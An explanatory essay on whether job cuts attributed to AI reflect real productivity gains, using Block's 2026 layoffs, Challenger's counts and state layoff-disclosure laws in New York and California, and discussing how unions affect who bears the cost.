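# AI-attributed job cuts: whether they reflect real productivity gains, and how unions affect who bears the cost

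## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

An AI-attributed job cut is one for which the employer publicly names artificial intelligence (AI) as a reason, whether or not AI was the cause. Software companies, banks, airlines and consultancies have all announced such cuts since 2023. In August 2026, The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report that put the total since May 2023 above 180,000. Executives, economists and unions disagree about how many of those jobs AI has replaced and about who should decide what happens to the people who held them.

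One announcement shows both disagreements. On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that its workforce would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Block was not in trouble, as its gross profit (revenue less the direct costs of earning it) had grown 17 per cent in 2025, to $10.36 billion. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that a "significantly smaller team" using the company's own AI tools could "do more and do it better", and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that the shares rose from $54.53 before the news to nearly $69 in after-hours trading.

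There is some reason to question whether AI made the cut possible. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* contrasts that explanation with Block's decision in November 2023 to cap its headcount at 12,000. When the company cut 931 jobs in March 2025, Dorsey told staff that it was not replacing people with AI, according to Benzinga's *Jack Dorsey Says Block Not 'Replacing Folks With AI'*. Eleven months later he gave AI as the reason for a cut more than four times as large. Either the tools changed a great deal in those months or Dorsey changed his explanation, and quite possibly both happened.

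The other question is who had a say in the cuts. In his note to staff, Dorsey wrote "i made this decision, and i'll own it". Every employee would learn that same day whether they were to stay, leave or enter "consultation", a procedure, required by law in some countries, in which the employer must hear staff or their representatives before dismissing anyone. The note also set the terms for American employees: 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health care and $5,000. Elsewhere the details would depend on local requirements, so two people doing the same job for Block could have quite different rights.

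### Cuts, layoffs and jobs never filled

An announced cut is a statement of what an employer plans to do. A layoff happens when the employer ends someone's job for reasons other than that person's conduct or performance (in Britain and Australia this is usually called redundancy). The number of people laid off can differ from the number announced. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, Block said it expected to cut more than 40 per cent of its staff, largely by the end of June, at a cost of $450 million to $500 million. It added that results might differ, and listed the expected benefits of AI tools among the uncertainties. The Australian software company WiseTech announced 2,000 cuts in the same week but spread them over two years, which leaves plenty of time for the plan to change.

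A company can also hire while it lays people off. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, told Estrada (2026) in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* that she expected to keep recruiting in sales and AI engineering. So a company that lays off 4,000 people may not have 4,000 fewer employees a year later. It may also make more cuts after a large one. Block was cutting again by November 2026, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider.

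Employers can shrink their workforce without laying anyone off. Attrition means not replacing people who leave, and a hiring freeze is a decision to stop filling most or all vacancies for a time. If a tenth of the staff leaves each year, a company of 1,000 that replaces nobody has 900 employees after one year and 810 after two, but none of those losses appear in layoff counts. Attrition also shifts the harm from current employees, who may get severance pay if laid off, to people who would have been hired. They usually never find out and get nothing.

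### Productivity and exposure

An executive who says AI lets a company manage with fewer people is making a claim about labour productivity, which is output per hour worked at a given quality. Suppose ten support agents, each working 40 hours a week, answer 1,000 customer questions a week, or 2.5 an hour. If AI lets eight agents answer the same number equally well in 40-hour weeks, the figure rises to just over 3.1, a gain of 25 per cent. If the eight have to work 50 hours each to do it, the total is still 400 hours and productivity is unchanged. If they do it by giving worse answers, the number of answers per hour still rises, but customers get worse service. The question of hours arises at Block, where Ahuja acknowledged that the remaining employees would take on more work in the near term.

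Outsiders rarely see figures like these, but they can divide a company's sales or profit by its number of employees. Ahuja used such a ratio to answer people who suspected ordinary over-hiring. She told Estrada that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

Most of the doubling in the last of those steps comes from dividing by a smaller number of people. Block forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026, which is $2 million each for 6,000 people but would be only $1.2 million each for 10,000. The rise from $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 is better evidence, since gross profit grew that year while the workforce did not, but AI is only one possible explanation. Roughly two-thirds of the growth in quarterly gross profit between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025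 came from the division that includes consumer lending, and a company can lend more without its staff working any faster. Ahuja might reply that AI helped to build the lending models. A stronger test of her claim is whether profit holds up after the cut, with quality and hours unchanged. The early news on profit, at least, was good for Block, which raised its full-year outlook in November 2026 (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

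Economists who study whole labour markets rely on a different concept, AI exposure, which is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A high score does not show whether AI will replace workers or help them. For example, a programmer whose software drafts half the code is highly exposed in either case.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) brief by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal, sorts American workers into fifths by their exposure scores. Unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, unemployment would probably have risen more in the most exposed fifth. However, the exposure scores come from a 2021 study, so they rank occupations by how much AI seemed likely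 to affect them before ChatGPT existed.

### Unions, collective agreements and works councils

A union is an organisation that represents workers in dealings with employers. Its main activity is collective bargaining, in which it negotiates pay and conditions with an employer for a group of workers. When the two sides settle, they sign a collective agreement, a contract that can set terms such as notice periods, severance pay, retraining and the order in which people lose their jobs. Without an agreement, the employer sets those terms within the limits of the law and each worker's individual contract.

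Union density is the share of workers who belong to a union. In a company of 1,000 people with 80 union members, density is 8 per cent. Low density usually goes with weak bargaining power, though in some countries a collective agreement also covers workers who never joined.

A works council is a body elected by employees, whether or not they belong to a union. Statute gives it rights to information, consultation and sometimes consent. An employer that consults the council must listen to its objections but may then go ahead anyway, unless the law requires the council's consent.

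### Where the parties stand

Executives like Ahuja and Dorsey hold that AI already lets smaller teams do more. Ahuja said Block had used its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months to automate workflows and draft emails. She cited a 40 per cent improvement per engineer since September 2025, apparently in code and features put into use, and said a risk model that once took a full quarter to build now took a fraction of that time. She also said managers planned the cuts from the bottom up, with no percentage target from above. Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reported that Dorsey was still arguing in August that Block was shipping products faster with about half the staff and that other businesses could do the same.

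This testimony deserves some weight because managers can see what their teams produce, which outsiders mostly can't. But the managers giving it also gain from being believed. Block's shares had lost 76 per cent of their value over five years, according to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026). That loss put Dorsey under pressure to change something, although he denied that the layoffs were related to financial performance.

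Sceptical economists attribute most of these cuts to over-hiring during the pandemic, weak results, a change of strategy or a wish to free up cash. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence of firms automating much work, and that many announcements were attempts to "impress" investors. Attributing cuts to AI when they were made for other reasons is called AI washing. Within days of Dorsey's announcement, Bloomberg published *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026). Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic, but said that it had corrected the mistake in 2024 and that over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" of a company that had since moved into lending and banking.

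Sceptics also cite national statistics. If employers were automating large numbers of jobs, output per hour across the economy should be growing faster, but in January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics found no such acceleration. The Irish Times noted that redundancies in the United States and Britain were not unusually high in the summer of 2026 either. This is good evidence against a general wave of replacement but much weaker evidence about any one company, since 4,000 jobs would hardly register in the statistics of a country with well over 150 million workers. Frey could therefore be right about most announcements even if Dorsey is right about Block.

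A third view is that AI mainly affects hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, is skeptical of the big layoff announcements but thinks AI has enabled much of the decline in hiring. In her view, people can do a little more with less, so companies can recruit fewer of them. Human resources executives describe something similar, which SIEPR calls "hiring avoidance". This view fits the poor job market for recent graduates, whose unemployment rate in the United States reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

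It has a problem with timing, though. Hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when AI could do little and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly. Once researchers adjust for such influences, the decline among entry-level workers becomes notable only in 2024, which is a more plausible date for an effect of AI. Simon herself also co-wrote a June 2026 study with contrary evidence, in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10 per cent over the following two years.

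Unions have an argument whichever of these accounts is correct. If AI does the work, they say, the employees who learned the tools and made them useful should share in the gains. One former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that staff had been pressured to use AI and had in effect trained their own replacement. If AI does not do the work, unions say employees should be able to challenge the stated reason for the cuts before they lose their jobs. Information Age's *4,000 jobs cut as Block goes all in on AI* reports that at WiseTech the union Professionals Australia demanded an urgent meeting with management and complained of "no real consultation, no real attempts to reduce job losses".

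Employers commonly answer that bargaining slows useful change, and that a firm that adapts late may lose customers and then more jobs than it set out to save. Dorsey did not mention unions in his note, but he made a similar case for acting at once, arguing that repeated rounds of cuts damage morale and that standing still is also risky. He also accepted that Block might have chosen some of the wrong people or roles. A union would say that consultation exists to catch such mistakes while they can still be corrected. Whether the delay does more harm than the mistakes is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between workplaces.

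### Why the date of a finding matters

Much of the evidence in this dispute goes out of date quickly. Executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7 per cent over three years, according to a working paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026. They answered that winter at the latest, with the models of the time in mind. The models in use in December 2026 are considerably more capable, so the same executives might answer differently now.

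However, the abilities of newer models do not show that older announcements were right. If an AI system can do a support agent's job in December, the system available in February may still have been unable to do it. A company that cut the job in February was relying on the system it had then or on a guess about the later one.

Effects can also appear years after a technology is introduced. Companies invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns did not show up clearly until the late 1990s, after firms had bought new software, retrained staff and reorganised. A study that finds no effect in 2026 may be correct but still be a poor guide to 2030. Dorsey's own forecast, that most companies would make cuts like Block's within a year, runs until February 2027.

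## What it can mean to say that AI caused a job cut

Saying that AI caused a job cut means that the job would still exist without AI. This is hard to check, partly because "without AI" can mean several things. A company might have kept the job if it had no AI system doing the work, if its managers did not expect to have one soon, if it were not paying for data centres, or if its customers had not switched to chatbots. Announcements seldom specify which. In October 2026, Barclays announced about 5,000 cuts in pursuit of "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI" (Chapman, 2026, *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI*). That wording would fit almost any of these explanations.

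In the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, distinguishes job cuts that AI makes possible from cuts that pay for AI. This distinction is useful, but announcements since 2023 have to be divided further, into five cases.

### Five cases that one announcement can cover

In realised substitution, an AI system already does the work of the jobs that the company cuts. Without the system, the company would have needed those people, or others like them, to do the same work. The best evidence is a record, made before the cut, of which tasks the system completed, how many and how well.

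AI can lead to a job cut by taking over only some of a job's tasks. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, argues in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* that language models can replace single tasks but not entire roles. If AI takes over 30 per cent of the tasks of ten people, a manager may be able to divide the rest among seven. Cappelli describes this kind of redesign as messy and often expensive, which is one reason to expect the actual replacement of workers to spread slowly. Another CFO Brew article put cuts resulting directly from AI productivity gains at about 1 per cent of layoffs in 2025.

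In an anticipatory cut, managers eliminate jobs they would otherwise have kept because they expect AI to do the work later. AI is a cause of the job loss, but there is no productivity gain yet and there may never be one. Two signs of such a cut are that the system goes into use only after people have left and that the announcement is in the future tense. Cappelli told Fortune that headlines may credit AI when companies actually say "We expect that AI will cover this work" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*). *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports cuts of this kind in a survey of executives.

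If the AI system arrives and works, an anticipatory cut becomes realised substitution. If it doesn't, the company has to rehire or leave work undone, and the people it laid off have lost their jobs because of its managers' mistake. It may take a year or more to find out which of these has happened.

A financing cut frees money to spend on AI. The company would have kept the job if it had not wanted to spend so much on AI, and AI may not be able to do the work. CFO Brew gives the example of a company that cuts staff in one product area to fund another where it plans to use AI more heavily. An occupation's AI exposure score is therefore a poor guide to who will lose their job this way.

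Evidence that companies cut jobs to pay for AI comes mostly from their budgets and the timing of the layoffs. Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to The Irish Times. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of American public companies in which some began laying people off before they invested heavily in AI, so those layoffs can hardly have resulted from that investment. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of businesses with annual revenue of at least $250 million. It found that 54 per cent planned to fund AI by cutting costs and reducing headcount in sales and administration, while only 4 per cent were funding it from savings that their existing AI had produced. Other companies may be spending such savings on something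 else.

Job cuts at a company that spends heavily on AI may cover little of that spending. Meta announced about 8,000 layoffs in 2026 and had committed $600 billion to data centres and AI researchers. Even if each laid-off employee cost $500,000 a year, the cuts would save $4 billion a year, a small part of that commitment. A company whose layoffs save so little relative to its AI spending may be cutting jobs more to reassure investors about the spending than to help pay for it.

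In AI-driven demand loss, a company cuts jobs because its customers use AI instead of buying from it. Suppose a translation agency's clients start using a chatbot for routine documents, and the agency lays off half its translators. AI caused those layoffs, since the clients would otherwise have kept ordering. But the remaining translators produce no more pages an hour than before, and the clients get most of the benefit. To show this, the agency would need evidence of orders lost to AI tools, ideally alongside steady demand for work that clients won't trust to a chatbot, such as certified legal translation. A fall in its share price would not be enough. The Irish Times noted that many of the software companies making layoffs had been hit by an AI-driven sell-off, but a sell-off reflects how investors expect customers to behave, and customers may not have changed their behavior yet.

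A company is AI washing when it blames AI for job cuts it would have made at about the same time without AI. Typical signs are falling sales, earlier over-hiring, a restructuring plan older than any AI project, and no working AI in the teams that lose people.

Some analysts use the term more broadly. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) quotes the research firm Forrester, which applies it to companies that attribute "financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". That comes close to including anticipatory cuts, in which a manager sincerely expects AI to take over the work, even if wrongly, rather than giving AI as a false reason for cuts made because the company needs cash. Since the press release might be the same in both cases, outsiders would need evidence from before the announcement to tell them apart, such as a pilot project or a staffing plan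 based on its results.

### When several causes act at once

Many companies are overstaffed and also use AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees but enough work for only 850, and AI then takes over the work of another 150. The company lays off 300 people and attributes the cut to AI. Without AI, it would still have had 150 people too many, so AI accounts for half of the cut. Often nobody can say which employees lost their jobs to AI and which to over-hiring.

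The company might have put up with its 150 surplus employees for years until AI gave it an occasion to act. They would have lost their jobs eventually, so the useful question is whether they would have lost them by now without AI. If AI brings a layoff forward from 2028 to 2026, the employee loses up to two years' pay from that job.

Sometimes either of two causes would have been enough for a job cut. Suppose AI can do the work of 300 people, and in the same year sales fall so far that the company would need 300 fewer people even without AI. The company cuts 300 jobs, as it would have if only one of these had happened. Because the jobs would have gone without AI, it seems that AI didn't cause the cut, but the same reasoning would show that the fall in sales didn't cause it either. The best description is that each was sufficient, and an executive who names only one gives a misleading account.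 Gal observes that companies rarely acknowledge such explanations together.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a bill introduced by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, sets a threshold to deal with mixed causes. It would require companies to report layoffs "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating the workers' functions, as well as jobs left unfilled for the same reason. This wording excludes financing cuts and demand loss, and probably most anticipatory cuts. But it lets each employer decide how much is substantial, and employers may have reasons to decide either way.

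### Why headcount and revenue per employee cannot settle it

Suppose a customer support company has 1,000 employees who resolve 10,000 cases a day, or 10 each. It lays off 300 of them and says AI made this possible. Headcount falls to 700 in each of the four situations below, so we can't tell from the size of the cut which one occurred.

| What happened | Cases resolved per day | Cases per remaining employee | Productivity |
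|---|---|---|---|
| (a) AI resolves 3,000 cases as well as people did | 10,000 | 14.3 | Higher, before counting the cost of the AI |
| (b) Demand falls to 7,000 cases | 7,000 | 10 | Unchanged |
| (c) AI fails and staff cannot keep up | 8,000 | 11.4 | No gain from AI, and customers wait |
| (d) The 300 jobs move to a contractor | 10,000 | 14.3 | Unchanged |

Cases per employee is more informative than headcount, but it is still misleading when the AI fails. In that case, 2,000 customers a day get no answer, and after five working days the backlog equals a full day's work. Cases per employee still rises because 700 people are now handling 8,000 cases a day, by working longer hours or rushing.

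Moving the jobs to a contractor raises the ratio exactly as much as successful AI does. The work still takes 1,000 people resolving 10 cases each, but 300 of them are on another company's payroll. The OECD's *Measuring Productivity* (2001), a manual for statistical offices, warns that outsourcing raises output per worker even when technology and efficiency have not changed.

The manual also describes measuring value added (sales minus the goods and services a company buys in) as a partial remedy. Suppose the support company earns $30 a case, pays the contractor $20 for each case it handles and buys in nothing else. Daily sales per employee rise from $300 to $429, or 43 per cent. Value added per employee rises only to $343, or 14 per cent, because the contractor's fee is subtracted.

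Revenue per employee, the ratio that companies most often publish, can hide even more. Suppose customers pay a fixed subscription that includes support, and none of them has cancelled yet. Revenue is then $300,000 a day and revenue per employee is $429 in all four situations, whether or not the AI works, whether customers ask for more help or less, and whoever employs the agents. A failed AI project would look as good as a successful one until customers began to leave. Raising prices would also increase the ratio, even if no one resolved any more cases. For reasons like these, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* bases its productivity figures on the quantity of goods and services produced, not on revenue.

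Surveys of companies give another reason not to treat a smaller workforce as proof of a gain. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner study in which 80 per cent of companies had reduced their workforces, but the reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. This finding is about companies in general, so some may still have benefited from their cuts. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) argues that a firmer assessment needs data on job postings and on workers' moves between jobs. Such data could show, for instance, that a company was advertising the jobs it had just cut, or that its former employees were now working for a contractor.

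### Subtracting the cost of the AI

Even when the AI works, the figure of 14.3 cases per employee overstates the company's gain because it leaves out the cost of the AI. Suppose each employee costs $200 a day. Before the cut, the company spent $200,000 a day to resolve 10,000 cases, or $20 a case. Afterwards, it spends $140,000 a day on 700 employees. If the AI costs another $40,000 a day for computing, licences, maintenance and correcting its mistakes, the total is $180,000, or $18 a case.

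The company now resolves 43 per cent more cases per employee, which is a real rise in labour productivity, but only 11 per cent more per dollar. The second figure is closer to what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls total factor productivity, which compares output with all the inputs used, including equipment and purchased services. If the AI cost $70,000 a day, the company would be spending more than before the layoffs, even though cases per employee would still be 14.3.

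The company also has to pay severance out of the savings. If it gives each person 20 weeks' pay, as Block's basic terms do, laying off 300 people costs $6 million, using the full $200 a day for simplicity. At a net saving of $20,000 a day, the company needs 300 working days, more than a year, to recover that.

AI has added only that same $20,000 for owners, customers and employees to share. If the AI fails or demand falls, the company has no gain from AI to share. A cheaper contractor might save the company money, but if it is cheaper because it pays lower wages, the saving comes from workers' pay.

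### A checklist for claimed gains

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, advises employers to define the problem AI is meant to solve and then measure the results against the status quo, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The same approach works for judging a claim that AI has replaced workers at a profit. A true claim may still fail some of these checks if the company keeps its records private.

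1. Executives can name the task that AI took over. "Resetting customers' passwords" is a task that outsiders can check, and "driving efficiency" is not.
2. The system was in use before the cut. If it came later, the cut was anticipatory at best.
3. Output and quality held up without longer hours. Error rates and response times usually show a problem sooner than revenue does.
4. The company did not replace the people with contractors or hire for the same jobs again. A little rehiring is normal. Data from the analytics firm Visier on 142 companies, reported in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), show that about 5.3 per cent of laid-off employees return to their former employer. That figure leaves out new people hired to do the old work, so job advertisements need checking too.
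5. The savings are larger than the AI bill, including the cost of correcting mistakes and, over a reasonable period, of severance.

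## How job cuts attributed to AI are counted

Most national totals of AI-attributed job cuts in the United States come from one private firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which publishes a monthly tally of the cuts that US-based employers announce. The firm sells outplacement, a service that employers buy to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The total of more than 180,000 that The Irish Times reported in August 2026 matches the firm's running count at the end of July. By the end of November the count had reached 214,218, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

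### What Challenger counts

Challenger sorts announced cuts by month, by the employer's industry and state, and by the reason the employer gives. It does not establish whether that reason is true or whether the cuts go ahead, and press reports can present planned cuts as jobs already lost. For example, Giella (2026) wrote in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that more than 75,000 jobs "were shed" in November, but the figure covers jobs employers said they planned to cut, some of them years later.

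The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 announced job cuts for November, up from 43,994 in October. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28 per cent, up from 1,265 in October. Over the first eleven months of 2026, they named it for 142,393 cuts, which was 21 per cent of all cuts announced and 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

An earlier article in Human Resources Director gives the total job cuts attributed to AI for 2025 and for January to July 2026. Subtracting these from the later totals gives the figures for the other periods.

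| Period | AI-attributed cuts announced | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | under 1,000 |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4,570 |
| January to July 2026 | 112,713 | 16,102 |
| August to October 2026 | 8,688 | 2,896 |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

Two-thirds of the cuts that Challenger has linked to AI since 2023 date from 2026. The growth has been very uneven, though. The published totals imply that employers attributed just 142 cuts to AI in December 2025.

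AI's share of announced cuts has grown even faster than the number, from about 5 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21 per cent in the same months of 2026, partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Total announced cuts fell 41 per cent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. More than half of that drop came from government, where announced cuts fell 92 per cent after an exceptional 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 per cent.

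Cuts with several causes are also hard to count. In November, "market and economic conditions" accounted for 25,107 cuts, and Human Resources Director adds these to the AI cuts to get 46,099, or 61 per cent of the month's total. That sum makes sense only if each job is listed under one reason. But the household goods maker Procter & Gamble named AI as one reason among others, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor. If a company blames both AI and weak sales for 10,000 cuts, anyone who assigns one reason per job has to put all 10,000 under one heading or guess how to split them.

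### Why the count jumps from month to month

Challenger records job cuts when an employer announces them, even if they will take years to carry out. The 20,992 cuts in November are therefore not a count of people who lost their jobs to AI that month. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. If a company announced that it would remove 12,000 jobs at an even pace over four years, it would lose 250 jobs a month, but the series would show 12,000 in the first month and none in the next 47.

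Challenger's release does not give the number of cuts it recorded for Procter & Gamble, but the company's plan seems to have had a large effect on the totals. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. In Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, the total rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, a record for that industry and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Together the two industries announced 22,518 cuts, more than the AI total for the month. A handful of plans could therefore account for nearly all the cuts attributed to AI that month.

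When an employer gives its target as a range, the count becomes somewhat more arbitrary. A cut of 20 to 30 per cent to a workforce of 50,000 could be counted as 10,000 jobs or 15,000, and the choice would change the national AI figure by 5,000.

From August to November, employers attributed about 7,400 job cuts a month to AI, less than half the average for January to July. The December news that AI-attributed cuts had reached their highest level since May was correct, but it followed a marked slowdown. A four-month average is steadier than a single month's figure, but it still depends heavily on a few large announcements, so it is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

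Challenger groups the cuts by the employer's industry rather than by occupation, so the series does not show how many white-collar jobs are affected. Procter & Gamble's product-supply workforce makes and ships its goods, so many of the jobs it plans to cut are probably in factories and warehouses. The automation that replaces them may involve robots more than chatbots. Challenger's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, referred to "AI and automation" together when he described the November plans.

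Technology companies lead the count of cuts for all reasons, with 178,450 through November, or 26 per cent of the total. But these companies employ salespeople, recruiters and sometimes warehouse staff as well as programmers, so the figures don't show how many programmers or accountants have lost their jobs to AI.

### AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs

The official estimate of layoffs comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which asks a sample of employers each month how many people they laid off or discharged. In 2025 the estimate was typically around 1.7 million a month. Challenger's AI-attributed cuts averaged about 12,900 a month in the first eleven months of 2026, just under 0.8 per cent of the 2025 figure.

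Monthly layoffs in late 2026 may have been somewhat lower than 1.7 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported in early December that new claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969. If there were 1.5 million layoffs a month, the share attributed to AI would be about 0.9 per cent, which hardly changes the conclusion.

The comparison is rough because the official survey counts people who have lost their jobs, while Challenger counts planned cuts. The survey also includes people fired for poor performance and those whose seasonal work ended. If companies carry out only some of their plans, or spread them over several years, the true share is smaller than 0.8 per cent.

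AI accounts for 21 per cent of job cuts by one measure and less than 1 per cent by another because the two measures use different totals. The 21 per cent is a share of Challenger's total, which averages about 63,000 cuts a month for all reasons, under 4 per cent of the official figure. Large companies with newsworthy plans are bound to feature heavily in Challenger's count. Most layoffs are never publicly announced, as when a restaurant closes or a builder finishes a project.

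The 21 per cent cannot be applied to all 1.7 million layoffs; doing so would give over 350,000 AI-related layoffs a month. But AI may have played a part in the layoffs nobody announced. If it caused 1 per cent of them, that would add some 16,000 a month and more than double the count.

### Cuts that the count leaves out

The count may also be too low, because it misses jobs lost through attrition. Suppose two insurers each expect AI to let them manage with 1,000 fewer claims handlers. One publishes a three-year plan to cut the jobs, and the other quietly stops replacing people who leave. After three years each has lost 1,000 jobs, but only the first insurer's cuts appear in Challenger's total. The count therefore depends partly on how openly companies discuss their plans, and it could rise because more companies disclose them.

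Lisa Simon and others believe AI mainly reduces hiring. If so, Challenger's tally of announced job cuts would miss most of the effect, even if it were accurate.

The count also depends on how employers word their announcements. Closings, restructuring and voluntary buyouts accounted for much of the November total that employers did not attribute to AI or the economy, and any of these can involve AI. Barclays cited both AI and "organisational simplification" for its cuts. If an American company cited only the latter, its cuts would presumably count as restructuring, even if software had taken over the work.

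The count therefore includes some cuts that AI did not cause and leaves out others that it did. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and nobody has good data on the size of either. According to an analysis of a disclosure bill for the California Assembly, policymakers lack reliable data on how AI contributes to layoffs, hiring freezes and job eliminations.

### What employers tell New York State

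Mass-layoff notices could help check what companies say in public. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects 50 or more workers at one location. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* explains that New York's version applies to companies with 50 or more employees and to some layoffs of as few as 25 people.

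In March 2025 the New York Department of Labor added a checkbox to its layoff notice form for employers to mark if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The department asks employers who mark it to name the technology. A little more than a year later, according to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Giella also reported in December 2026 that no notice had cited AI, but only for "the year since" the change.

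That result is hard to reconcile with Challenger's figures, in which employers across the country attributed about 5 per cent of the cuts announced in 2025 to AI. If 5 per cent of the companies that filed in New York had attributed cuts to AI, about eight would have marked the box. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Challenger's is a share of jobs and a few large companies may account for most of it, but the complete absence of AI from the New York forms still needs some explanation.

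AI may have contributed to none of these layoffs. Kristin Devoe, a spokesperson for the governor, has said that the department follows up with every employer to make sure its filing is accurate. Amazon, for example, gave an "economic" reason and explained that it no longer needed people it had hired to meet the pandemic surge in online shopping. Such follow-up can catch a carelessly completed form, but officials would need the company's internal staffing plans to disprove a plausible explanation.

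The form may also be too vague to produce useful answers. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A company making a financing cut could truthfully leave the box blank because technology has not taken over any of the work, and one making an anticipatory cut may not yet have a technology to name.

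Some employers may also give investors one account and regulators another. The form records only the employer's own answer, so it can't show whether this happens. The empty boxes are therefore weak evidence that AI causes no layoffs. They are better evidence that a company's public claims about AI can differ from its answers on an official form, and that neither measures how many layoffs AI causes.

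### Laws and bills that would require more

Other states have started to ask for more than New York's checkbox. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 requires WARN notices to address whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more detailed law, Senate Bill 951, on 30 September 2026. It applies when an employer has to give notice of a mass layoff, a relocation or a closure that AI or other automation has caused "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires the notice to carry a statement at the top that it concerns a "technology displacement". The employer must then give:

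- the number, occupations and locations of the layoffs that are substantially due to automation;
- the job functions that AI or other technology will take over;
- the type of AI system or other technology responsible.

The state's Employment Development Department must publish summaries of these notices, with statewide totals every quarter. The notices would improve on Challenger's count by identifying occupations and tasks. The text refers to functions that "will be automated", so it could plausibly cover some cuts made in anticipation of automation, as well as cuts where AI has already replaced workers. Like the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, it seems to leave out cuts made to finance AI spending and cuts made because AI has reduced demand for a company's products.

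Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law changes neither the size thresholds nor the penalties. A mass layoff in California still means 50 or more people within 30 days, at a site that has employed at least 75 in the past year. A company that lays off 40 people because of AI therefore does not have to report AI's role. Neither does a company that decides AI was not a substantial cause, a judgement that this law also leaves to the employer.

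CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would also have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI, or pay up to $500 a day. Legislators removed that requirement. Instead, the department must report to them by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, and may then recommend a notice requirement. According to the California Employers Association (2026), the department already runs a dashboard on AI and employment that draws on unemployment-insurance data. Such data can show which industries are losing jobs, but probably not whether AI was the reason.

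Giella says California's law takes effect in July 2027, but the signed text sets no date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

New York's legislature has gone further than California's, though its bill had not become law as of the latest reports. The AI Labor Information Act would require annual reports from every publicly traded company doing business in the state and from other businesses there with more than 50 employees. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says these reports would include employees displaced because of AI, reductions in hours, and positions the business chose not to refill. They would also include jobs and hours that AI added, which tallies of cuts leave out. The bill's main supporters include unions such as the Communications Workers of America and the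 Teamsters.

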